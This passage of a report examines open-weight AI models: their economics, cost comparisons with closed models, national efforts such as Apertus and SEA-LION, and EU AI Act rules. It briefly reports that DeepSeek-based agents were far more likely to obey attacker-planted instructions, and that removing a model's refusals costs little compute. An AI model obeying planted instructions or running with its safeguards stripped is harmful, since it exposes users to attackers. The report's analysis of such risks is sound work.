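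Events since the paper came out in March 2026 show that wide use doesn't remove the need for chips, at least for the largest models. On 19 November an American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Sources told Reuters that if Moonshot lost that access entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. They also said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.2, could be delayed until 2027. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. As Luong says, improving a model is cheaper than starting again, but Z.ai still wants the bigger model.

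### Can open release pay for itself at the frontier?

Closed developers also spent more than they earned in 2025. According to Epoch AI figures based on projections from December 2025, Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and about $9.7 billion in expenses that year. Demand and spending have both grown rapidly since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

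The Chinese companies spend far less than OpenAI, whose research compute in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's in the following period and 35 times as much as MiniMax's. Z.ai spent 58 per cent of its money on research compute in the first half of 2025. If that share held for the whole year to June, its total spending was around $370 million. MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees, and Dolphin Research, which writes for investors, considers it a relative strength that the company's revenue covers its payroll. That is a low standard, because about 300 research staff at the monthly cost Dolphin Research gives would cost some $80 million a year, well below what the company spends on research compute.

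Open weights make it harder to earn this money back, because competitors can sell the same model without paying for the research. Suppose Z.ai charged Kimi K2.5's price of $1.20 per million tokens and spent half of that on running the model. It would have to sell 360 trillion tokens a year, or about a trillion a day, to cover $216 million of research compute. If other hosts forced the price down by 40 per cent, the profit per million tokens would fall from 60 cents to 12, and Z.ai would have to sell five times as many. A closed developer also has to cut prices when a rival does, but nobody else can sell its exact model.

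Cloud companies and chip makers can bear this, since they earn money when people run the model and don't need to earn it from the model itself. For a company that sells only access, open release pays while the company is catching up, because its research is relatively cheap and the attention brings in customers and investors. At the frontier, it would have to pay to find out what works and then give the results to competitors that had spent nothing on them. No independent company has yet shown that it can release frontier models openly at a profit. Meta and Mistral both put limits on reselling in the licences of their largest models in October 2026, which suggests that they don't expect free weights to pay for themselves.

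## When is an open model cheaper to use?

Open-weight models usually cost much less per token than the best closed ones, even when a customer pays another company to run them. The lower price saves money only if an open model does the job about as well, and open models are still somewhat less capable.

### How far behind open models are

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time since that date.

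Epoch AI uses a lenient standard for deciding that an open model has caught up. The scores depend on which test results are included, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

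A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is, because that depends on how fast the leaders improve. The average gap in Epoch AI's scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in June, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

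The difference matters most on long, hard tasks. Mozilla, which promotes open AI, puts the overall performance gap at just 3 per cent. But Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model 67.9, which means the open model failed almost twice as many tasks. Small weaknesses add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is only 36 per cent.

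Public tests probably also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly would make the gap look larger than it is.

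The lag also varies by field. Open models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The general estimate from May predates Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover the newest open or closed models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*).

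### A possible saving of $25 billion

Many customers pay for closed models when a cheaper open one has better test scores. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated what this costs customers, using daily records from OpenRouter for May to September 2025 combined with published test results. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market for paid access to language models.

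Closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens and accounted for 96 per cent of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens that summer, while open models cost $0.23, which is 87 per cent less. Output tokens cost more, but customers use far fewer of them. Open models averaged about 90 per cent of the closed models' score on a test of PhD-level science questions.

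Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition. On OpenRouter, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but at identical prices, so Anthropic presumably set them.

Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed ones, even after adjusting for price and test scores. They then simulated customers switching to open models. For each week, they identified closed models for which an open model was cheaper and scored higher on a test, and moved all of the closed model's tokens to the open one. For instance, Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00.

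They repeated the simulation with four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement. Total spending fell by 57 to 80 per cent, with a median of 70.6 per cent. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, the median reduction would save $24.8 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the saving ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Customers could not simply collect this amount as savings. The calculation scales up OpenRouter's revenue nearly 200-fold and assumes that a model with a higher test score is at least as good at each customer's own work. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Nagle and Yue treat the figure as the value that buyers put on everything except price and test scores. They also estimated that open models were already saving their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion, compared with the cheapest closed model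 of equal quality.

### More of the tokens, little of the money

Customers have moved a lot of work to open models since then. Open-weight models handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a June 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, according to the investor Tunguz. Their share of tokens on a similar service for business applications, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 11 per cent in April to 36 per cent in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that it reached 62 per cent on 22 August.

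Spending on open-weight models has grown much more slowly than their use. In July they accounted for 36 per cent of tokens but only 8.6 per cent of spending at list prices, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 30 per cent of tokens and 65 per cent of spending. These shares imply that all other models cost, on average, about six times as much per token as the open-weight ones, roughly the ratio that Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

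The most capable open models cost much more than the cheapest ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for nearly all of the growth in open models' share of spending in July, and customers paid more than 11 times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. Someone who needs an open model for difficult agent work will therefore save less than the averages suggest.

### Why buyers stay with closed models

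Quality on hard tasks is probably the main reason customers keep paying for Claude when they already use a cheap model and can easily switch. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. Yet in programming, the largest use, Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending, while DeepSeek processed almost a third of the tokens.

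Switching costs more for companies that have built a product around one model. They may have spent months adjusting their instructions to how that model behaves, and with a new model those instructions can cause errors that only show up in use. They would also have to repeat their tests and perhaps retrain staff. Closed developers also sell more than a model, and Interconnects compares their products to Apple's because the parts work together and are hard for others to copy.

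Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, though their data can't show how much each one matters. A large developer can offer support and accept legal responsibility when something goes wrong, while a small host may do neither. Managers may also choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. Some buyers may not have noticed that a better and cheaper model has come out.

Some distrust of Chinese models is mistaken. Nagle and Yue met people who feared that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a Chinese model even if it ran on the company's own machines. Weights can't send data anywhere by themselves, so the risk of interception depends on who runs the server and what other software is on it. But a model can still behave badly on a trusted host. In the American government's tests, agents based on one DeepSeek model were far more likely to obey instructions planted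 by an attacker, so buyers have good reason to test for this.

### The price of a million requests

Suppose a company uses a model to write short replies to a million customer emails, each sent with some background information. If each request has 3,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output, the total is 3 billion input tokens and 500 million output tokens. The example assumes that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

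| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $22,000 |
| Mistral Large 4, higher price | $1.36 | $4.18 | $6,170 |
| Mistral Large 4, lower price | $0.68 | $2.09 | $3,085 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $750 |
| Ministral 3 14B | $0.20 | $0.20 | $700 |

Published sources give different prices for Mistral Large 4. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price listing from the day after the model's launch in October, lists the lower price and the prices of the two small models. Ioplus, a Dutch news site, gave the higher price on 11 November. The lower price is exactly half the higher one, so it may have been an introductory offer. The calculations below use the higher price unless otherwise noted. Because Mistral limits reselling, buyers can't count on the competition that made DeepSeek's models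 cheap.

At the higher price, Large 4 costs $15,830 less than Opus. The saving disappears if Large 4 needs about 3.6 times as many tokens for the same work, for example because it has to try several times. Models that reason at length before they answer can use many more tokens, which customers usually pay for as output. If only the output grows, Large 4 can write about 8.6 times as much before it costs more than Opus. But an agent typically rereads its earlier work at every step, so its input grows too. Mistral gives customers some control over token use by offering three reasoning modes that trade performance against cost.

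Correcting a model's mistakes can cost more than its tokens. The saving here is 1.6 cents per request. If an employee spends $5 worth of time correcting each bad reply, about 3,200 extra mistakes would cancel the $15,830 saving. The open model would make that many with an error rate only 0.3 percentage points higher than Opus's. A company that sorts old emails for an archive can ignore such a difference, but one that sends refunds automatically probably can't.

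### Running the model on rented processors

A company can also download Mistral Large 4 and run it on its own or rented hardware. Eight processors at an assumed $2.50 an hour each cost $20 an hour, or $14,600 for a month of 730 hours. The company pays this whether or not anyone uses the model, so the cost per request depends on how many requests there are:

break-even requests per month = monthly cost of the machine ÷ hosted price per request.

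At $0.00617 per request, that comes to about 2.4 million requests a month. At 3,500 tokens per request, the machine has to process about 3,150 tokens per second, day and night. Further requests cost almost nothing until the machine reaches capacity.

| Alternative to self-hosting | Break-even requests per month | Average tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.66 million | 880 |
| Mistral Large 4 at the higher price | 2.4 million | 3,150 |
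| Mistral Large 4 at the lower price | 4.7 million | 6,300 |

Comparing self-hosting with Opus makes self-hosting look much better than it is. Anyone satisfied with Large 4 could also pay a host to run it, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows.

The model first has to fit in the machine's memory. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral's documentation. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 GB, which leaves little working space on eight H200 processors. The company running the model would need a 4-bit version, which might be less accurate, or newer processors with more memory, which probably cost more than $2.50 an hour.

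A speed of 3,150 tokens per second looks achievable. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so this speed requires about 310 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek got more than that from each of its processors during training. Generating output is slower than reading input because the model produces one token at a time, but only 450 of the 3,150 tokens are output. If each reply appears at 30 tokens per second, the machine has to generate 15 replies at once on average. A real system may be slower than this estimate, so a buyer should measure the speed before renting for a year.

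Few companies have such steady demand. If all the requests arrive during a 40-hour working week, the machine must handle about 13,200 tokens per second in those hours and sits idle for the other 128 hours of the week.

The $14,600 also leaves out the cost of staff to install, monitor and update the system. Adding $10,000 a month for part of an engineer's time raises the break-even point to 4 million requests. A second machine, in case the first one fails, would raise it by another 2.4 million. Hosts may also charge much less for input that customers send repeatedly, such as standing instructions. In the October price listing, this input costs $0.07 per million tokens, about a tenth of the normal input price. A customer who gets this discount would need even more requests before self-hosting became cheaper.

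### Which option suits which work

Self-hosting a very large model is cheapest for a company that can keep several machines busy around the clock. One engineer can look after ten machines almost as easily as two, and a few spare processors are enough for all ten. Most other companies will save more by paying a host that keeps its machines busy by serving many customers.

For narrow tasks, such as sorting complaints or extracting dates from invoices, a small model may be good enough. Processing the million requests with a hosted copy of Ministral 3 14B would cost about 3 per cent of what Opus costs. The model also fits on a single processor, which at $2.50 an hour costs $1,825 a month. Running it that way is cheaper than using Opus above about 83,000 requests a month, but cheaper than paying a host for the same model only above about 2.6 million, because hosts charge so little for small models.

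Keeping data private can justify self-hosting even when it costs more. A hospital with 200,000 requests a month would pay about $1,230 to use Large 4 through a host and $14,600 to run the model itself. The extra $13,400 a month would keep patients' records in the building, assuming the hospital could put the machine there for the same price. A small model on one processor would give the same privacy for much less, so the hospital should first find out whether it needs the large one.

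The closed model is better value for hard tasks that come up rarely. A team that asks 2,000 difficult questions a month would pay $44 for Opus and $12 for Large 4. If each question were ten times as long, the difference would be about $320 a month, and a single wrong answer in an engineering or legal project could easily cost more than that.

Companies with both easy and hard requests can send everything to the open model first and pass only the failures to the closed one. If Large 4 handled 80 per cent of the million requests and Opus the rest, the bill would be $10,570, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. This works well for programming, where automatic tests catch many failures, but less well for legal summaries, because someone has to read them to find out which are wrong.

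## What do smaller states gain from public repositories?

Most governments can't afford to develop a frontier model, but many want AI that works in their own languages and that no foreign supplier can switch off. They can train a smaller model from scratch, adapt a foreign open-weight model, or pay for access to a closed one. Public repositories make it possible to adapt a foreign model by letting states download its weights. They also make training from scratch cheaper, because states can download other people's data and training code.

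### Most models are for English

Laufer and colleagues found that more than 75 per cent of the models on the Hub that state a language list English. Chinese comes second with 4.4 per cent, although Chinese developers now lead in downloads. Derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parent models, and they drift towards English. The researchers found no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though developers were publishing more Chinese models.

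These figures suggest that a government looking for a good Khmer or Lao model will get little help from the millions of derivatives. It will probably have to adapt a multilingual base model itself. The figures come from labels that uploaders write themselves, so they don't measure how well a model handles a language.

### What each option requires

Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asia, give an idea of the effort involved in training and adapting.

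| | Train from scratch | Adapt an open model | Buy closed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 5 million GPU-hours (Apertus, 70 billion parameters) | about 8,700 GPU-hours (SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters) | none for training |
| Text | 15 trillion tokens | 33.5 billion tokens, plus example conversations | test questions and reference documents |
| People | about 100 named in the technical report | 31 named in the paper on version 3 | a few engineers, and native speakers to check answers |
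| If the supplier withdraws | the state keeps the model and the method, but still needs chips | the state keeps its copy, but needs another base for the next version | the service stops |

Closed access is the easiest option to start with and gives a state the most capable models, but the developer decides what to sell. OpenAI, for example, restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, so a government can't assume it can buy the capability it most wants.

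### Switzerland trains its own model

Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 processors. By the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek-V3, the larger one took

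6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, which has more weights but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. At the speed DeepSeek got from its processors, the training would take about 5.1 million GPU-hours, or 52 days on 4,096 processors, and would cost about $10 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Experiments and failed runs cost extra. They took between 50 and 82 per cent of all the hours in Ai2's projects, and the same share would bring the Swiss total to between $20 million and $57 million, without salaries. A rich country can easily afford this, but many poorer ones can't.

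The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English. The team used only openly available text and left out websites that opt out of AI crawling. If a site had opted out by January 2025, the team also removed its pages from older collections. To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team used a training method that skips some tokens when it adjusts the weights, so the model never learns a whole passage. This largely worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times. A ministry worried about copyright or privacy can check all this because the team published its code and data scripts.

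Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models whose developers keep their training data secret. These are the developers' own results, and competing models have improved a great deal since September 2025. A model trained on text in a language isn't necessarily fluent in it. The later training, which teaches the model to answer questions, covers 149 languages, and the tests covered 94. The paper came out with the models, so it can't include data on how many people went on to use them.

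### Singapore adapts foreign models

AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch but has since built on foreign models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made version 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained each model on another 200 billion tokens, 55 per cent in South-East Asian languages, 25 per cent in English and 20 per cent in computer code. The English text helped the models retain existing skills, which further training on new material alone tends to erase.

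The team rented eight Amazon servers, with eight GPUs each, for about six days to train Llama and ten to train Gemma. Ten days comes to 15,360 GPU-hours, or about $31,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests for the region's languages, the training raised Llama's score from 41.5 to 61.8 and Gemma's from 55.3 to 69.4. Llama gained more, but Gemma still scored higher because it started well ahead. A state therefore needs good tests in its own languages before it chooses a model to adapt.

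The team stopped using Llama for version 4. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), it trained a Gemma model on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages and a Qwen model on about 100 billion in seven. AFPBB News' *中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し*, a Japanese version of an article by the state-run China News Service, gives two reasons for the move to Qwen in November 2025: Alibaba had trained Qwen on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and had helped adapt the model. Both are plausible, but the article also calls Qwen the only official flagship base, although the team was also using Gemma.

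In September 2026 AI Singapore changed supplier again. Its *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. Training the larger one took 32 GPUs for 187 hours, then roughly 112 GPUs for a day. At $2 an hour, those 8,700 GPU-hours would cost about $17,000, less than the cost of handling a million customer emails with Claude Opus 5.5. This excludes staff, data, experiments and the far more expensive pre-training, which Nvidia had already paid for.

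| Language | Nvidia's original (120 billion) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Burmese and Tamil account for more than 60 per cent of the average gain. The original model was almost useless in Burmese but did well in Indonesian, so an average over many languages can hide very poor performance in one. Adaptation helped the smaller model less. Its average rose from 46.9 to 51.6, but its Thai score fell from 62.9 to 62.6, although the developers write that all seven languages improved. The scores compare SEA-LION only with Nvidia's models, so they don't show whether it beats a closed model in Burmese, or whether Nemotron was a better choice than a newer Gemma or Qwen.

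The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one. A customer who pays by the token would pay about five times as much for a page in these languages, and the model's input would hold only about a fifth as much text. Extra training data can't fix this. The team would have to replace the tokenizer and change the tables of weights that depend on it, which it left for later. Being able to design a tokenizer for its own languages may be the best technical reason for a state to train a model from scratch.

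The evidence of use is patchy. The Taiwanese journalist 何 reports in *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它* that developers in Indonesia and Thailand have built models and applications on SEA-LION. Dell Technologies (2026), which sells the computers, says that SEA-LION runs offline on its PCs as part of a program that transcribes speech. Neither account shows how many people use it.

### African languages and the shortage of text

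For many African languages, a shortage of text limits developers more than a shortage of processors. InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu, along with English and French. It has about 400 million parameters, and the company trained it from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens, roughly one six-thousandth of the text used for Apertus. One pass over that text takes about a millionth of the computing power that the larger Apertus model needed, so a university could pay for it. Lelapa AI reported that InkubaLM does well for its size at judging whether a text is positive or negative. But such a small model can't do most of what people expect from a chatbot, and a bigger one would need text that nobody has collected yet.

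Smaller states can use public repositories to build on each other's work. The Apertus team published training examples for African languages and tested its models in several that, as far as it knew, no open model had covered. A team in Nairobi or Lagos can download this material, add its own texts and start from a model that has already learned grammar and general knowledge from other languages.

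### South Korea and the meaning of home-grown

In 2025 South Korea's government set out to develop home-grown models with about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). It organised the programme as a knockout competition. It picked five teams from 15 applicants, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*.

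The first round of eliminations, in January 2026, led to a dispute about what counts as home-grown. Teams could earn up to 40 points for test results, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user feedback, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. They also had to train their models from scratch. Naver Cloud, an early favourite, had used the part of Alibaba's Qwen that turns images into numbers, including its weights. The ministry decided that the model was not independent and eliminated the company. Naver replied that it had developed the reasoning parts itself and that the image component was a proven outside module, according to Venture Square.

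Naver's argument is reasonable if the aim is a model that works without foreign permission, because Alibaba can't recall a downloaded component. But the ministry wanted Korean companies to be able to build every part, and Naver's model didn't demonstrate that. Every SEA-LION model since version 3 would also fail that standard.

The ministry also eliminated NC AI, which fell short of the minimum test score, Digital Today reports. The government wanted four teams in the next stage, so it opened an extra place. Neither eliminated team wanted to try again, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). A start-up, Motif Technologies, later became the fourth team.

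Motif then lost in August despite having the best test results. Its model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31), according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). Experts and users liked it less, and its overall score was 65.8 points, behind SK Telecom (70.6), Upstage (69.9) and LG (69.0), according to Kim (2026). The result may still be fair, since good test results don't guarantee a useful model. But the three remaining companies finished within 1.6 points of each other, and LG fell from first place in January to third, so their ranking is weak evidence of which model is best.

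All four models were also a long way from the original target. Claude Fable 5 had reached 60 on the same index in June, and 95 per cent of that is 57. (Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so the comparison is rough.)

In October the government announced a second, much larger programme. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027 in a model that can compete with the leading open Chinese models, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The companies involved must match the money. The original competition continues, and its two winners can each use 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours per team, more than enough for a final training run the size of Apertus's. Nam expected the government to name the winners by the end of 2026, but Lee, writing six days later, said it will name them in February.

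The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the two programmes meet different needs. The first should spread AI through industry and public services, and the second should deal with cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that Korea needs both, because companies and public bodies will probably prefer the stronger model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first programme was also meant to reach the frontier, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Choi's objection is more serious, because a fixed budget can't guarantee that Korea will keep up with leaders who spend more every year.

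### How much independence a copy brings

Supporters of open weights often describe them as a way to achieve AI sovereignty, a state's ability to use and control AI without depending on others. Hugging Face, which benefits when governments publish and download models, argues that open weights let public institutions train models on local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware. Open weights do provide some of this independence, since a tax office with a copy of SEA-LION on its own machines can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government does.

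Having a copy of a model doesn't guarantee access to a newer version. When Meta launched the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, programmes built on Llama could keep their models but had no new Llama to move to. AI Singapore had already switched to other base models. It couldn't transfer its adapted weights to them, but its training data, tests and staff experience were still useful. A state that wants to be able to change suppliers should therefore invest in those first.

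Leslie Teo, who runs SEA-LION, defines sovereignty as having a choice. He told 何 that his team has trained models from scratch and could do so again in the worst case, so suppliers know that Singapore can turn down a high price. He also argues that a public ranking of how well models handle the region's languages pushes Google, Anthropic and Alibaba to improve theirs. If he is right, the ranking gives Singapore influence over models that it could never afford to build.

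An adapted model also keeps much of what its original developer trained into it. American government testers found Chinese Communist Party narratives in answers from downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, and American models have their own slants. A state can remove some of these slants with further training, but it has to test for them first.

The biggest remaining dependence is on chips. Suppose each person in a country of 10 million sends one request a day, or 300 million a month in total. If a machine with eight processors can handle 5 million requests a month, the country needs 60 machines. At $14,600 a month each, they cost $10.5 million a year, about 600 times as much as the computing for SEA-LION's latest adaptation. With open weights, the state avoids the cost of pre-training, but it still has to buy or rent 480 processors, most likely from an American company. Even South Korea,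 which has some of the world's largest chip makers, has set aside 83 per cent of the public money in its new programme for 10,000 Nvidia processors.

Many states also rely on foreign hosting. AI Singapore trained version 3 of SEA-LION on Amazon's servers, and the American company Cloudflare sells access to version 4. Cloudflare charges $0.35 per million input tokens for *gemma-sea-lion-v4-27b-it*, which is cheap and convenient for a small firm in Manila. If Cloudflare stopped offering the model, the firm could move to another host. But 何 notes that most of Singapore's AI products still depend on technology from large foreign companies, and doubts that the country would earn even a passing grade for independence from them.

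Access to AI may be a better measure for a small country than independence. In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that the region needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible, regardless of who builds the most capable model. Open weights help with all three if the state has machines to run them on. If a foreign government cut off new chips, a country with its own processors and a downloaded model could keep running its ageing system for years, whereas a country that relied on a closed service could lose it overnight. It probably makes sense for most small states to adapt open models for everyday public services, keep enough processors at home to run the essential ones, and pay for closed models for the hardest work.

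## Which laws and platform rules govern model sharing?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed rules on publishing AI models. It applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers who publish on the Hub. Its rules are lenient for most open models.

### Which duties open models escape in the EU

The duties fall on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission, which enforces them, counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, an 8-billion-parameter model reaches that threshold after training on about 2 trillion tokens. Training InkubaLM, the small model for African languages, took less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the duties don't apply to it.

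A provider normally has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- follow a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and don't need a representative, unless the model presents a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data. According to the Act, publishing a model's weights reveals a good deal about the model but very little about its training data. A one-sentence summary like the one on Muse Glimmer's model card wouldn't be enough, because the Commission's template calls for the main datasets and the most heavily used websites.

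The Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

A model counts as free and open under the AI Act only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's design and use. The Act doesn't require the training code or full data information, so an open-weight model under Apache 2.0 can qualify even though it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Commercial restrictions disqualify a model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the example of dual licensing, where commercial users have to pay. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 probably don't qualify, because both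 require some companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access.

A developer can also lose the exemption by gating access. Under the guidelines, collecting users' personal data in return for access counts as a form of payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no money from it. A developer who asks for names and email addresses to track dangerous uses should therefore keep the exemption, but not if it passes them to its sales team.

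Losing the exemption matters little to a company like Meta, which produces most of the documentation for its own purposes, but it matters more to a university or a small company.

### Why the largest open models lose the exemption

The Act presumes that a model presents a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply even if the model has a permissive licence, because publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. The Act also notes that a developer may find it harder to comply after an open release, which is a reason to notify the Commission early.

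Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta must therefore meet the full set of duties, unless it can convince the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk. Because it published the model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. A developer who released such a model today would have to comply at once. Some of the duties fit open weights badly. Meta can report only the incidents it hears about, and protecting the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them.

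DeepSeek-V3 and Switzerland's Apertus are general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. Apertus, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, can use the exemption.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a less firm rule, in which the Commission judges each case separately and presumes a significant change above one third. Either way, few current modifications use close to that much compute.

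Suppose a hobbyist trains an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 10 million tokens of customer emails. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Because the compute needed to train a given model grows in proportion to the amount of text, the hobbyist would need about 12 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many, to reach one third of the original training compute. The hobbyist therefore has no obligations as a provider. Even AI Singapore trained a Qwen model on only another 100 billion tokens, about 0.3 per cent of the original amount.

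People who build on a model face a stricter limit if nobody outside knows how much compute the original took. The limit is then a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original presents a systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. AI Singapore also trained a Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens. If this was the version with 27 billion parameters, the training took about 8 × 10²² operations, more than twice the lower of these limits. AI Singapore avoids that limit only because Google disclosed that it had trained the original on 14 trillion tokens.

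A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all of the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The compute test has a serious gap because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" copy of a systemic-risk model would therefore normally have no obligations under these rules. The one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards is itself a significant change. It would then have to find the uploader, who may be anonymous.

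### What the Commission can do

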